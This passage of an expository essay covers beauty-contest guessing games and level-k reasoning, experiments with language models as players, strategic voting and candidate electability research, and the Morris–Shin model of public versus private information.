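| Average guess | | 31.5 | 33.4 |
| Target | | 21.0 | 22.3 |

Under level-k, level-2 players win and level-3 players reason one step too far, because they assume that nobody is naive. Under cognitive hierarchy, level-3 players win with a guess close to that of level-2 players under level-k. A guess of about 22 or 23 could therefore come from a level-2 player in the first model or a level-3 player in the second, so we can't tell from the guess alone how many steps the player took.

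### Newspapers and two-player games

Newspapers later ran contests like Ledoux's with thousands of readers. Richard Thaler organised one in the Financial Times in 1997, and the winning number was 13. *Strategizing with AI* (Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues, 2025) reports that 64% of the players in a Financial Times contest explained their guesses in terms of best responses.

The same survey of earlier work shows how much guesses depend on who is playing. In groups of 18 with p = 2/3, first-year economics students averaged 29, while audiences at game theory conferences averaged 19. People who score higher on tests of cognitive ability choose lower numbers, and people under stress choose higher ones. Guesses also fall over repeated rounds when players aren't told the results, though more slowly than when they are.

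A player who guesses high, however, may understand the game and expect the others not to, or she may not understand it herself. *The Keynesian beauty contest revisited* notes that people who discover the equilibrium don't necessarily choose it. With only two players, beliefs about the opponent can't justify a high guess. The average is halfway between the two guesses and the target is below it, so the lower guess always wins and zero cannot lose. Yet when Brit Grosskopf and Nagel tried this game in 2008, only 10% of students and 37% of the audiences at economics and psychology conferences on decision-making chose zero.

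Many of the professionals missed it too, so some of the high guesses in larger groups probably come from confusion rather than a careful forecast of other people's confusion. An average of 37 cannot show how much is due to each.

### Sixteen games per player

Nagel's clusters have another possible explanation. Suppose a player rules out everything above 66.7, because no sensible person would choose a number that high, and treats the remaining numbers as equally likely. She expects an average of 33.3 and names 22.2. A level-2 player also names 22.2, but for a different reason.

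Costa-Gomes and Crawford (2006), in *Cognition and Behavior in Two-Person Guessing Games*, used 16 games to tell such players apart. Their 88 students played in pairs, changing partners each time and not learning the results. Each player had her own multiplier and range of allowed guesses, and she earned more the closer her guess was to her multiplier times her partner's guess.

For example, suppose a player may guess from 100 to 500 and has a multiplier of 0.7, while her partner may guess from 300 to 900 and has a multiplier of 1.3. If she is at level 1, she expects her partner to guess 600 on average, so she guesses 420. If she is at level 2, she expects a level-1 partner to guess 390, so she guesses 273. If she rules out her partner's pointless guesses (those above 650) and expects the average of the rest, she guesses 332.5. In equilibrium she guesses 210. The four rules give different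 guesses in this one game, so a player is very unlikely to match one of them by accident across sixteen such games.

Forty-three of the 88 students each followed a single rule to within half a unit in at least seven games, although each game offered hundreds of possible answers. Twenty of them were at level 1, 12 at level 2 and 3 at level 3, while 8 played the equilibrium. Nobody matched the crossing-out rule this closely. Costa-Gomes and Crawford argue that the 35 students at levels 1 to 3 can't have been confused about the game, because their guesses were exact best responses to a definite but mistaken belief about their partner.

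The students also had to look up the ranges and multipliers on a screen, and the researchers recorded what they looked at. Using these records along with the guesses, the researchers could reliably classify 55 of the 88 students. None of the rules described the other 33 well.

### Where the reasoning starts

Level-k reasoning needs a starting point. In Nagel's game it was 50, apparently because 50 is halfway between 0 and 100. Benhabib, Duffy and Nagel (2019), in *(De)-Anchoring Beliefs in Beauty Contest Games*, let players name any number, positive or negative. The equilibrium was still zero. With a multiplier of two-thirds, 55% of players chose a number from 0 to 10, compared with fewer than 10% in Nagel's experiment, and the average was about 14.

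The new game also paid players by their distance from the target instead of giving a single prize, but earlier experiments had found that this makes no difference to behaviour. The more likely explanation is that zero is the natural middle when players can choose negative as well as positive numbers.

In another version, each player received a private random number from a distribution centred on zero. Her target was this number plus a multiple of the other players' average. Because the private numbers average out at zero, everyone naming her own number is an equilibrium. Guesses varied much less than in the version without private numbers. People who began with private numbers also stayed closer to zero when they later played without them, even though they received no feedback in between.

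These results make it hard to infer a fixed depth of reasoning from a guess of 33. The level-k model can still predict them if level-0 players start at zero, because level-1 players then name two-thirds of zero, and everyone names zero. But this prediction depends on which number strikes people as the obvious one, which the model does not specify. Costa-Gomes and Crawford assumed in advance that players start from the middle of their partner's range, and many guesses matched the resulting predictions exactly. So economists can sometimes predict the starting point, at least when the rules provide a range.

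Depth of reasoning may not be a stable trait either. Alekseenko and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Georganas and co-authors, which found that people's strategic sophistication varies between families of games. Depth of reasoning also depends on the opponents, since people name lower numbers against graduate students than against undergraduates.

### Language models as opponents and players

People also name lower numbers against language models. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (Barak and Costa-Gomes, 2025), 72 students played three-person games with p = 2/3. Their choices averaged 29 against other students and 23 against two models, ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2. Those who chose zero against the models said they expected the models to reason well and, more surprisingly, to cooperate.

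In fact both models had chosen 50. The students' mistake did little harm to their results, because any number below 50 beats two opponents who both choose 50.

Later models choose much lower numbers. Alekseenko and colleagues gave five of them the rules of 16 earlier experiments and described the original participants as their opponents. They collected 50 answers from each model in each setting. The table gives the averages for three of the settings, all with 18 players and p = 2/3.

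| Opponents | People's average | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 4 Maverick |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nagel's students | 36.7 | 22.0 | 22.2 | 16.2 | 14.9 | 2.8 |
| First-year economics students | 29.3 | 26.1 | 23.7 | 20.6 | 23.3 | 15.9 |
| Game theory conference audiences | 19.0 | 20.5 | 21.6 | 15.3 | 7.4 | 0.7 |

Alekseenko and colleagues describe the models as more sophisticated than the people because their guesses are generally closer to equilibrium, but a guess closer to equilibrium does not necessarily win. Two-thirds of the average guess among Nagel's students is about 24.5, so the two GPT models would have come close to the target and Llama 4 Maverick would have missed it by more than 20. None of the five models identified zero as a guess that cannot lose in the two-player game.

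Rewording the prompt with synonyms also changed the averages. GPT-4o mini's average against Nagel's students rose from 22.2 to 33.5, while Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell from 14.9 to 7.5.

In *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, Kim (2025) told 28 models that they were playing against humans, other AI models, or AI models like themselves, and varied nothing else. For 21 of the models, the median guess was 20 against humans and 0 against either kind of AI. Kim calls this self-awareness and concludes that the models rank themselves above other AIs and humans.

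The evidence that the models have a special view of themselves is thin. It is mostly a small difference in average guesses, 5.4 against other AIs and 3.7 against similar ones. The large gap between their guesses against humans and against AIs shows that they respond to a description of their opponents, but they could have picked up from texts about this famous game the idea that computers play the equilibrium. *The Influence of Human-inspired Agentic Sophistication in LLM-driven Strategic Reasoners* (2025) uses two-player games partly to reduce bias from such training. Three of the older or smaller models in Kim's test each kept the same median guess against every kind of opponent. GPT-3.5 Turbo guessed 50, Claude 3 Haiku 33 and Claude 3.5 Haiku 22, which are the textbook guesses for levels 0, 1 and 2.

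A model's size seems to affect its guess. Alekseenko and colleagues found that among older Llama models, the average guess against Nagel's students fell from 53 for the smallest to 18 for the largest. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) studied the Qwen 2.5 family and concluded that a model's size sets its level, which then stays fixed throughout a game. Teo's guessing game had only one round, so the evidence that the level stays fixed comes from a different game, in which players repeatedly contribute to a common pot.

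*BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models against records of real people playing with p = 2/3. The best of the 20 models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1, won 17% of their sessions. Claude Opus 5 won 16% and GPT-5.6 Sol 10%. How good these figures are depends on group size, since a player in a group of six would win about one game in six by luck.

The older GPT-4.1 won more often against people than GPT-5.6 Sol did, even though it answered only 78% of a set of economics olympiad questions correctly and GPT-5.6 Sol answered 95%. Perhaps GPT-5.6 Sol overestimated how well its opponents would reason, as a game theorist who names zero does, but the win rates alone cannot confirm this.

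### From two-thirds of the average to a majority

When p is below 1, a player wants to guess slightly lower than everyone else, and only the closest guess wins. A majority vote, by contrast, rewards everyone who sides with the crowd. Players in the guessing game are therefore more like Keynes's professional investors, who try to move just before the others, than like his newspaper competitors.

Long chains of reasoning also matter less in a vote. Costa-Gomes and Crawford point out that Keynes's degrees of reasoning start from people's true preferences, whereas level-k players in the guessing game start from random numbers. In the contest with three faces, where half of the competitors like B best, level-0 competitors name their own favourites. Level-1 competitors expect this, so they name B. Competitors at level 2 and above expect everyone to name B, so they name B too.

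One step of reasoning is therefore enough to hide what the other half prefer. About half of Nagel's players chose numbers close to what one or two steps would give, and some went further. This suggests that many ordinary people can reason far enough to abandon an honest vote if they know which option is popular and get a reward for matching it.

The experiments are much less informative about which option will win. In the guessing game with p below 1, each further step of reasoning leads to a guess closer to zero, and the group's guesses approach zero over repeated rounds. With p = 1, if the last average was 60, any number of steps leads to 60, so a group that starts with a bad answer may stay there. A group's movement towards zero is no evidence that voters in token staking, where people lock up digital tokens behind an answer, would move towards the truth, although some defenders of token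 staking cite guessing-game experiments in its support.

The standard guessing game also cannot measure how often a reward for agreement makes people misreport what they think, because nobody prefers 22 to 33 or has seen evidence for it. Benhabib and colleagues describe an experiment, published by Fehr and co-authors in 2018, that is closer to Keynes's case. Pairs of people tried to choose the same number from 0 to 100, so p was 1. When they had no other information, they chose 50, which was just the middle of the range the experimenters had given them.

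## Elections in which voters guess at one another, from 1993

Voters usually care who wins, unlike players in a matching game, who don't mind whether the group settles on 50 or 60. This gives voters another reason to forecast one another's choices. A voter whose favourite has no chance may back a tolerable candidate who does, so as not to waste her vote. Political scientists call this strategic voting. It can look exactly like an entry in Keynes's newspaper competition, because both the voter and the entrant drop their favourites after guessing what others will do.

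The difference is in the payoffs. If candidate W wins, a voter i who cares about the outcome gets:

u_i = v_i(W)

Here v_i(W) is the value to voter i of W winning. *Theoretical comparisons of electoral systems*, by the economist Myerson (1999), says that a voter's welfare depends on who wins, "not the candidate to whom he gives his vote". A voter who earns a prize for siding with the winner has the same payoffs as in the majority game, 1 for naming W and 0 for naming anyone else.

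With two candidates, the first voter never gains by voting for the one she likes less, whatever she expects the others to do. Only the second voter is in a pure beauty contest, because she should abandon her favourite as soon as she thinks the other candidate is more likely to win.

### A favourite with no votes

With three candidates, both kinds of voter may abandon their favourite. Suppose 100 people vote under plurality rule, where each person casts one vote and the candidate with the most votes wins. Everyone expects the others to abandon A, and expects B to beat C.

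| Voters | Order of preference | Vote if they care who wins | Vote if they earn a prize for naming the winner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | A, B, C | B | B |
| 24 | A, C, B | C | B |
| 26 | B, A, C | B | B |
| 20 | C, A, B | C | B |
| Result | | B 56, C 44 | B 100 |

A is the first choice of 54 voters and the last choice of none. In a two-way race, A would beat B by 74 to 26 and C by 80 to 20. Yet A gets no votes, and no single voter can change the winner by returning to A, because the count would then be B 55, C 44, A 1.

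Voters who care about the outcome and dislike B vote for C, although they expect C to lose, because only C might stop B. The count therefore shows how many people prefer B to C, but not how popular A is. When voters are instead offered a prize for naming the winner, the count shows neither of these things.

In a large electorate, the prize is also a much stronger incentive than the chance of changing the result. Suppose a voter would pay £1,000 to have her second choice win instead of her third, and her vote has a one in 100,000 chance of deciding between them. Voting strategically is then worth about a penny, unless she also counts the effect on everyone else. A slight distaste for misreporting her preference could outweigh that. A £5 prize for naming the winner pays £5 to anyone who guesses correctly, even in a landslide.

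### Expectations that come true

Myerson and Weber (1993), in *A Theory of Voting Equilibria*, gave a general account of how expectations like these sustain themselves. A vote matters only when two candidates are in a close race for first place, so each voter considers how likely each pair of candidates is to be in one. She then votes based on these beliefs and her preferences. In a voting equilibrium, everyone's votes produce a result that justifies the beliefs behind them.

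Take a voter for whom a win by A is worth 10, a win by B is worth 6 and a win by C is worth nothing. Let p_AB be the chance that her vote decides a race between A and B, and so on. Compared with staying at home, her votes are worth:

Voting for A: 4p_AB + 10p_AC

Voting for B: 6p_BC − 4p_AB

If the three close races are equally likely, she should vote for A. If a close race between B and C is more than three times as likely as either of the others, she should vote for B.

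In Myerson and Weber's model, voters think a candidate expected to trail is much less likely than the leaders to be in a close race. If everyone expects A to come last, A's supporters desert A, who then does come last. If the same 100 people instead expect a race between A and B, C's supporters switch to A, who wins 74 to 26. If they expect a race between A and C, A wins 80 to 20. The same preferences thus support three equilibria, and the majority's favourite loses in one of them.

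Myerson and Weber distinguish campaigning to change what voters want from campaigning to change only their view of who can win. B could win this election without making anyone like B more, if B's campaign convinced voters that A had no chance.

It is hard to believe that 54 people would all give up on a candidate most of them like best. Myatt (2007), in *Theory of Strategic Voting*, objects that such complete desertion depends on assuming that the electoral situation is common knowledge. When voters have different impressions of a candidate's support, some desert and others stay. Even then, if A's two groups of supporters desert at the same rate, A loses to B once more than a third of them have gone.

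### What the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem says

In the 1970s, the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that no ordinary voting rule can completely remove the need for this guessing. Their theorem covers rules that choose one winner from the voters' rankings without using chance, where at least three candidates can win. Under any such rule, either one voter dictates the result or some voter can sometimes get a better result by submitting a false ranking.

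Instant-runoff voting eliminates the candidate with the fewest first choices and transfers those ballots to each voter's next choice. Suppose 41 people rank C first, 30 rank A first and 29 rank B first. All of A's supporters rank B second. Of B's supporters, 17 rank A second and 12 rank C second. If everyone votes honestly, B is eliminated and C beats A by 53 to 47. If just one of A's supporters ranks B first instead, A is eliminated and B beats C by 59 to 41, so that voter gets her second choice instead of her last.

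The theorem doesn't prove that honest voting is usually unwise, or show how often a false ranking would help. The voter in this example would need to know the other 99 ballots almost exactly.

The theorem also does not cover beauty contests, because it assumes that voters care only about who wins. Such voters never gain by misreporting their preferences in a majority vote between two candidates. A prize for agreement can make people misreport even then, as it did in the two-option matching game. So the theorem does not explain why people misreport when there is such a prize, and using a voting rule to which the theorem does not apply does not make them honest.

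### Electability

The guessing is easiest to see in American primaries, where a party's voters choose a candidate who must then appeal to a different electorate. These voters often talk about "electability", meaning whether other people will support a candidate. Abdul El-Sayed, who ran for governor of Michigan in 2018, recalled party insiders telling him that they weren't racist, but that people outside the southeast of the state were, so he couldn't win.

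The political scientist Regina Bateson, who had run for Congress, uses the term "strategic discrimination" for when people hesitate to support a candidate because they think others will object to the candidate's identity. In the first of three experiments in *Strategic Discrimination* (2020), she showed 1,947 American adults profiles of imaginary candidates for governor, varying only the candidates' race and sex. Respondents rated white men "very electable" 37% of the time, Black men 35%, white women 32.5% and Black women 30.4%. The gap between white and Black men could have been due to chance.

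Some respondents may have been expressing their own prejudice, which Bateson did not measure. She did ask what percentage of other Americans would refuse to vote for a woman for president. The average guess was 47%, whereas the estimate from an earlier survey that let people admit this indirectly was 13%. The differences in electability ratings came mostly from people who overestimated others' prejudice.

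The other two experiments used real candidates. Bateson recruited online participants who had voted in 2016 for someone other than Donald Trump and who opposed his re-election. They chose the three of eight leading Democrats who they thought had the best chance of beating him in 2020. Some first read a short message. The first two messages below come from the experiment with 1,702 people, and the others from the one with 2,219.

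| Message | Candidate ranked likeliest to beat Trump | Without message | With message |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Male voters are the key to victory | A woman | 15.6% | 7.7% |
| White voters are the key to victory | A Black candidate | 9.2% | 4.0% |
| Most Americans would vote for a woman or a Black candidate | A woman | 12.8% | 16.5% |
| A Black woman won a mostly white district that had backed Trump | A woman | 12.8% | 21.7% |
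| Black voters are the key to victory | A Black candidate | 4.9% | 15.9% |

Bateson concludes that candidates gain more by showing a path to victory than by correcting people's beliefs about prejudice. The correction had no statistically significant effect, although the results don't rule out a modest one. These experiments measured people's forecasts of who could win, not their votes.

Corbett, Voelkel and colleagues (2022) studied voting intentions in the same primary. *Pragmatic bias impedes women's access to political leadership* reports six studies with 7,895 participants in all. In the first, 76% of 984 likely Democratic primary voters thought a woman would find it harder than a man to beat Trump. The researchers asked these voters whom they would most want as president if that person were guaranteed to win, and then whom they would vote for. People who most wanted a woman were about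 13 percentage points more likely to switch to a man than people who most wanted a man were to switch to a woman. Among those who wanted a woman, switching was more common if they doubted that women could win.

This was only a correlation, so the researchers then tried to change people's beliefs. They told some of 1,385 participants that 52.5% of voters said they were very or extremely ready for a woman president. Those participants came to think the country was more ready, but they were no more likely to vote for a woman. Perhaps a bare majority is not very reassuring. A voter may also believe that others are ready for a woman and still expect her to lose because of hostile media coverage.

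Evidence about election results worked better. In three further experiments, with 1,475, 459 and 3,002 people, some participants read that women do as well as men in American general elections. Corbett and colleagues measured how likely people were to vote for each candidate and calculated the women's share of the total. Across the three experiments combined, reading the evidence raised that share by about 3 percentage points. When participants in the largest experiment, which used a nationally representative sample, had to name a single candidate, the share choosing a woman rose by only 0.6 points, which could easily be chance. So beliefs about electability probably change some votes, but the messages influenced few people.

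### Newer tests

Later studies have mostly found the same gap between what people want and what they expect. Green, Schaffner and Luks (2022), in *Strategic Discrimination in the 2020 Democratic Primary*, studied how nearly 3,000 likely primary voters judged electability, using imaginary candidates with randomly varied traits. Hassell and Visalvanich (2024), in *Perceptions of Electability*, did the same with 2,051 Americans from both parties, who each judged eight pairs of candidates for Congress. Being a woman lowered a candidate's chance of being judged the more electable by about 3 percentage points, and being Black or Hispanic by about 6.

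But Democrats in that experiment were about 5 points more likely to vote for a woman than for an otherwise identical man, even though they had just been asked who was more likely to win. Doubts about electability may have reduced this advantage but did not remove it.

*The Preference-Expectation Gap in Support for Female Candidates* (Kato, Lu and Endo, 2025) reports two similar experiments in Japan, with 1,803 and 2,406 participants. Participants preferred female candidates by 3.5 to 5.4 percentage points but thought male candidates were more likely to win. This gap between preference and expectation was wider among women than among men. Trump was not a candidate in these hypothetical elections, so the expectation that men will win does not depend on having him as the opponent.

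Kato and colleagues had not tested whether the gap changes what people do. *The Preference-Expectation Gap and Its Consequences for Candidates from Underrepresented Backgrounds* (2026) tests this with surveys in Japan and among Democratic primary voters in the United States, and adds young and gay candidates to the comparison. It finds that low expectations discourage people from giving time and money to candidates they prefer.

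### When the forecast is right

A voter can have good reason to weigh electability. Suppose a primary voter values a win by her favourite at 10, a win by a compromise candidate at 8 and a win by the other party at 0. If the favourite has a 35% chance in the general election and the compromise candidate has 50%, nominating the compromise candidate is worth 4 to her on average and nominating the favourite 3.5. If the favourite's chance were 45%, nominating the favourite would be worth 4.5, so she should not switch over such a small disadvantage in electability.

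Women do not seem to be at much of a disadvantage in elections. Schwarz and Coppock (2022) cite studies in which women win about as often as men, including one of elections to the US House of Representatives from 1980 to 2012. Equal win rates can hide prejudice if women have to be better qualified than men to get on the ballot. But a primary voter is judging a woman who is already on the ballot, so the record of similar women is still a reasonable guide to her chances.

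Presidential elections are much harder to judge. After Kamala Harris entered the 2024 race, commentators asked whether the country was ready to elect a multiracial woman, according to CU Boulder's *Kamala Harris and the 'electability' trap* (2024). Harris lost to Trump, as Hillary Clinton had in 2016, while Joe Biden beat him in 2020. Three elections are too few to separate the effect of a candidate's sex from the other differences between them. The question will come up again in 2028. In *The Truth About Democratic Primary Voters*, a memo for the advocacy group Third Way, De la Fuente and Erickson (2026) conclude from a survey of 1,400 likely primary voters that these voters care more about winning than about ideological purity.

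People's forecasts also tend to favour what they already want. In Hassell and Visalvanich's experiment, respondents with strong ideological views were about 11 points more likely to call an extreme candidate electable than a moderate one, while moderates were about 7 points more likely to call the moderate candidate electable. Some earlier research had found that extreme candidates lose votes in general elections, although less so in recent years. People who argue that a candidate is electable may therefore be making an honest forecast or presenting their own preference as one.

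A forecast can also be correct only because many people share it. In the example with 100 voters, anyone who says A cannot win is right, since nobody else is going to vote for A. Similarly, if donors all withhold money from a candidate because they expect her to fail, she may lose for lack of funds, and her defeat would not show that voters objected to her.

### Polls, secret ballots and other voting rules

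An opinion poll can overturn or reinforce such an expectation, depending on what the pollster asks. If the pollster asks the 100 voters whom they like best, 54% name A, and publishing that figure gives A's supporters a reason to return. If the pollster asks how they intend to vote, 56% say B, 44% say C and none say A. A real vote can have the same effect as a poll. In 2007, many Black voters doubted that white Americans would vote for Barack Obama, but his victory in the Iowa caucuses in January 2008 showed them that many would.

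Publishing voters' true preferences has the opposite effect when there is a prize for naming the winner. Once everyone knows that 54% like A best, the other 46% have a reason to name A too.

A secret ballot makes it hard to reward people for voting for the winner, because nobody can check how they voted. This is why most elections are not pure beauty contests, although some voters may still enjoy having backed the winner. Donors and politicians who make endorsements act openly, so a new governor can reward those who backed the winning side early. Even with a secret ballot, voters can still desert a favourite they think will lose.

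Runoffs and ranked ballots reduce the need to guess how others will vote. Under instant-runoff voting, a voter who likes A best and B second can rank A first even if she thinks A is hopeless, because her ballot passes to B if A is eliminated. In the example with 100 voters, all 54 of A's supporters could safely do this, and A would win at once. In a two-round election, she can vote for A in the first round and B in the second, unless she fears that C will win outright in the first. She still has to guess when A is strong enough to reach the final but too weak to win it, as in the instant-runoff example above.

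Approval voting lets people vote for as many candidates as they like. If the 100 voters expect a race between B and C, A's supporters can approve both A and whichever of those two they prefer. B then gets 56 approvals, A at least 54 and C only 44, so the expectation is wrong. Once voters see that the real race is between A and B, the 30 who approved both have a reason to drop B, and A wins comfortably. Voters still have to guess, but only to decide how far down their ranking to approve. Myerson and Weber found that when candidates choose their own policies, approval voting leads to a winner at the middle of the range of voters' opinions, whereas plurality barely restricts what position the winner of a three-way race can hold.

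The Borda count, which gives two points for a first place and one for a second, creates a different temptation, to hurt the strongest rival by ranking it last. If the 100 voters rank honestly, A beats B by 154 points to 82. If the supporters of B and C all put A last, A wins by only 108 to 102.

All these rules help voters who care about the result, but they do little for a voter who earns £5 for putting the eventual winner first. If she expects B to win, she should put B first, even on a ballot that lets her support A without risk.

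## Why shared news crowds out private knowledge, from 2002

A voter who deserts her favourite knows that she is doing it, but people can also give too little weight to what they know privately while sincerely trying to be right, if they gain by keeping their choices close to one another's. Morris and Shin set out the standard model of this in *Social Value of Public Information* (2002). They had in mind central banks, whose announcements reach every trader at once. They mention that Australia switched its trade figures from monthly to quarterly because errors in the monthly ones seemed to be making markets too volatile.

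The model fits any group that has to estimate something. Suppose some mining engineers each estimate how many thousand tonnes of ore a mine holds. Call the true amount θ and engineer i's estimate a_i. Her payoff is:

u_i = −(1 − r)(a_i − θ)² − r(L_i − L̄)

The term with θ penalises her for missing the truth. L_i is the average squared distance between her estimate and everyone else's, and L̄ is the average of L_i across the group, so she also loses if she strays further from the others than the average engineer does. The number r, between 0 and 1, sets how much agreement matters. Because of L̄, the others lose whatever one engineer gains by agreeing. Morris and Shin therefore measure the group's performance only by its average squared error, the average of (a_i − θ)².

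In a very large group, one engineer cannot shift L̄. She does best where a small change in her estimate no longer helps, which means (1 − r)[a_i − E_i(θ)] + r[a_i − E_i(ā)] = 0. Here E_i is her expectation and ā is the average estimate. Rearranging gives her best response:

a_i = (1 − r)E_i(θ) + rE_i(ā)

With r = 1/2, a player names the midpoint between her best guess at the truth, θ, and her best guess at the average of the others' choices. If everybody knew θ, they would all name it, so they could match both the truth and each other.

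### Deriving the weights

Suppose a published survey puts the ore at y, and each engineer has drilled a test hole of her own, which suggests x_i. Both figures contain random error:

y = θ + η

x_i = θ + ε_i

The survey is a public signal, since everyone sees it and knows that the others have seen it too. The test hole is a private signal. The precision of a signal is 1 divided by the variance of its error, so a signal whose typical error is twice as large has a quarter of the precision. Let α be the precision of the survey and β the precision of each test hole. If the errors are independent and bell-shaped, and the engineer has nothing else to go on, her best estimate weights the signals by precision:

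E_i(θ) = (αy + βx_i) / (α + β)

Now suppose the other engineers all put weight k on their own drilling and 1 − k on the survey. Their drilling errors cancel out in a large group, so their average estimate is kθ + (1 − k)y. Our engineer does not know θ, so she expects this average to be kE_i(θ) + (1 − k)y. Her best response becomes:

a_i = (1 − r + rk)E_i(θ) + r(1 − k)y

Her own drilling enters only through E_i(θ), where it has weight β/(α + β). Her total weight on it is therefore (1 − r + rk)β/(α + β). In equilibrium she uses the same weight as everyone else, so this must equal k, and solving for k gives:

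k = β(1 − r) / [α + β(1 − r)]

Her equilibrium estimate is therefore:

a_i = [αy + β(1 − r)x_i] / [α + β(1 − r)]

Morris and Shin prove that there is no other equilibrium. Each engineer acts as if her own evidence had precision β(1 − r) instead of β.

When α = β = 1 and r = 1/2, the two signals are equally accurate, so each deserves a weight of 1/2, but the survey gets 2/3. If the survey estimate is 60 and her drilling suggests 40, she believes the mine holds 50 but names 53.3. Her choice is rational because she expects the others to name 56.7 on average, and 53.3 is halfway between that and 50.

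Her higher-order beliefs explain the shift. She thinks the mine holds 50, so she expects the others' test holes to average 50 as well. They will combine that with the survey's 60, so she expects their best estimates to average 55. By the same reasoning, she thinks they expect one another's best estimates to average 57.5. Each further step brings the expected average closer to 60, because the survey is the only evidence she knows the others have seen. The more agreement matters, the more these higher-order beliefs affect her estimate. Share prices can involve a similar repeated averaging of expectations.

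| r | Weight on the public signal if both are equally precise | Weight on the public signal if the private one is ten times as precise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | 9% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 17% |
| 0.75 | 80% | 29% |
| 0.9 | 91% | 50% |
| 0.99 | 99% | 91% |

As r approaches 1, the private signal's weight falls to zero, however good the signal is. When r equals 1, the game has many equilibria, as does the guessing game with p = 1.

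### When better news makes people less accurate

Subtracting θ from the equilibrium estimate leaves an error of [αη + β(1 − r)ε_i] / [α + β(1 − r)]. On average η² is 1/α and ε_i² is 1/β, so the average squared error is:

[α + β(1 − r)²] / [α + β(1 − r)]²

More precise private signals always reduce this. A more precise survey has two opposing effects, because the survey's own error shrinks but the engineers lean on it more, and they were already leaning on it too much. Differentiating with respect to α shows that the average squared error rises with α only if:

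α < (2r − 1)(1 − r)β

If r is 1/2 or less, the right-hand side is zero or negative and a better survey always helps. If r is above 1/2, a better survey does harm when β/α exceeds 1/[(2r − 1)(1 − r)]. The product (2r − 1)(1 − r) is largest at r = 3/4, where it equals 1/8. A better survey can therefore do harm only if the private signals are more than eight times as precise as the public one, and the threshold is higher for any other r above 1/2.

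The table takes this most harmful value, r = 3/4, and sets the precision of the private signals at 1.

| Precision of the public signal | Average squared error in equilibrium | Average squared error if people weighted signals by precision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No public signal | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1/8 | 1.33 | 0.89 |
| 1/2 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.41 | 0.33 |

A survey with a precision of 1/8 should get a weight of 1/9, but the engineers give it 1/3. Their squared errors are then a third larger than if nobody had published the survey.

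### Is the harmful case realistic?

Many readers took the result as a warning against openness at central banks, and The Economist covered it in 2004 under the headline "It's Not Always Good to Talk". Svensson (2006), in a comment also titled *Social Value of Public Information*, accepted the mathematics but drew the opposite conclusion. A central bank spends far more on collecting and analysing data than any private forecaster, so its information is very unlikely to be only an eighth as precise as a private forecaster's. Svensson cites a 2000 study by Christina and David Romer, which found that the Federal Reserve's forecasts were more accurate than private ones.

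Svensson also compared publishing with not publishing at all. People are better off with the public signal whenever α is above β(2r − 1), which is always less than β. A public signal at least as precise as each private one is therefore always better than none. People also always share some information, so having none is not really an option, and they may already share enough that any improvement in the public signal would help.

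This is convincing for central banks, but less so for other sources of shared news, such as a rumour or a headline, which may be much less accurate than the evidence of someone who has studied the matter. The factor of eight applies to the variance, so the public signal's typical error needs to be only about 2.8 times as large as a private signal's. The requirement that r exceed 1/2 may be harder to meet, because it means people must care more about agreeing than about being right.

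Morris, Shin and Tong (2006), in a reply with the same title, accepted Svensson's conclusions but noted that a public signal can still need to be almost as precise as a private one before publishing it is better than withholding it. If r is 0.95, for instance, it must be at least 90% as precise. They also questioned the assumption that everyone's errors are independent. If a mistaken conventional wisdom has taken hold, people's private signals share an error, and a central bank that studies the market may pick it up too.

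In their example, r is 1/2 and all the private signals contain a common error. The bank has one source that shares this error and one that does not. It can publish its best estimate from both sources or only the figure from the independent one. When the two sources are equally precise, the combined estimate has half the variance of the independent figure. But people's average squared error is 0.39 if the bank publishes the combined estimate and 0.35 if it publishes the independent figure. The more accurate announcement leaves people less accurate because it repeats the error already in their private signals.

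Svensson thought it more sensible to assume that the bank's tainted source contains only as much of the common error as each private signal does. The combined estimate is then much better, and publishing it cuts the average squared error to 0.20. The example therefore proves that a fairly precise public signal can do harm, but not that it is likely to. Morris and colleagues also had the broader worry that a central bank watches markets to learn about the economy, but the more successfully it shapes traders' beliefs, the more it sees "merely its own reflection".

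Whether more precise public information helps also depends on whether agreement is useful in itself. In the original model, the group as a whole gains nothing from agreement. In 2005 the economist Michael Woodford changed the model so that the group does gain when people act alike, and in that version more precise public information always helps.

Others have looked for ways to reduce the overreaction without withholding the news. In 2008, Camille Cornand and Frank Heinemann proposed giving precise information to only some people, so that it is less widely shared knowledge. *Optimal Public Information Dissemination* (Hüning and Meub, 2016) added a second period in which the news reaches everyone else through the media or through other people's actions. Those who hear first then react even more strongly, because they expect the rest to follow. The authority should therefore tell fewer people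 at the start.

### Measuring the weights in the laboratory

In *Measuring Agents' Reaction to Private and Public Information in Games* (2010), Cornand and Heinemann also tested how much weight people actually give to public signals. They ran sessions in Strasbourg with 288 participants, mostly students. In each round, a computer paired participants at random and drew a hidden number between 50 and 450. Each player saw a private signal and a signal she shared with her partner, both within 10 of the hidden number. With r = 1/2, she earned 200 points minus the squared distances from her choice to the hidden number and to her partner's choice.

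*Limited higher order beliefs and the welfare effects of public information* (Cornand and Heinemann, 2015) gives average weights that include further sessions at r = 0.75. The table restates them as weights on the public signal, next to the predictions for equilibrium and for level-2 players. A level-1 player names her best estimate of the hidden number, and a level-2 player chooses the best response to level-1 players.

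| r | Equilibrium | Level 2 | Measured |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 49% |
| 0.25 | 57% | 56% | 52% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 63% | 56% |
| 0.75 | 80% | 69% | 66% |
| 1 | 100% (as r approaches 1) | 75% | 76% |

People leaned towards the public signal, and leaned further when agreement mattered more, but by much less than in equilibrium. At r = 0.5, they shifted from equal weights by about a third of the predicted amount. At r = 1, the hidden number had no effect on pay and the public signal gave both partners an obvious number to name, yet players still gave the private signal about a quarter of the weight. Experience may reduce that weight, since players named the public signal exactly in 35% of choices when the r = 1 game came early in the session and in 61% when it came last.

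Part, but not all, of the shortfall came from players misjudging what their partners knew. When Cornand and Heinemann asked players what they thought their partners believed, the players gave the public signal too little weight in their answers.

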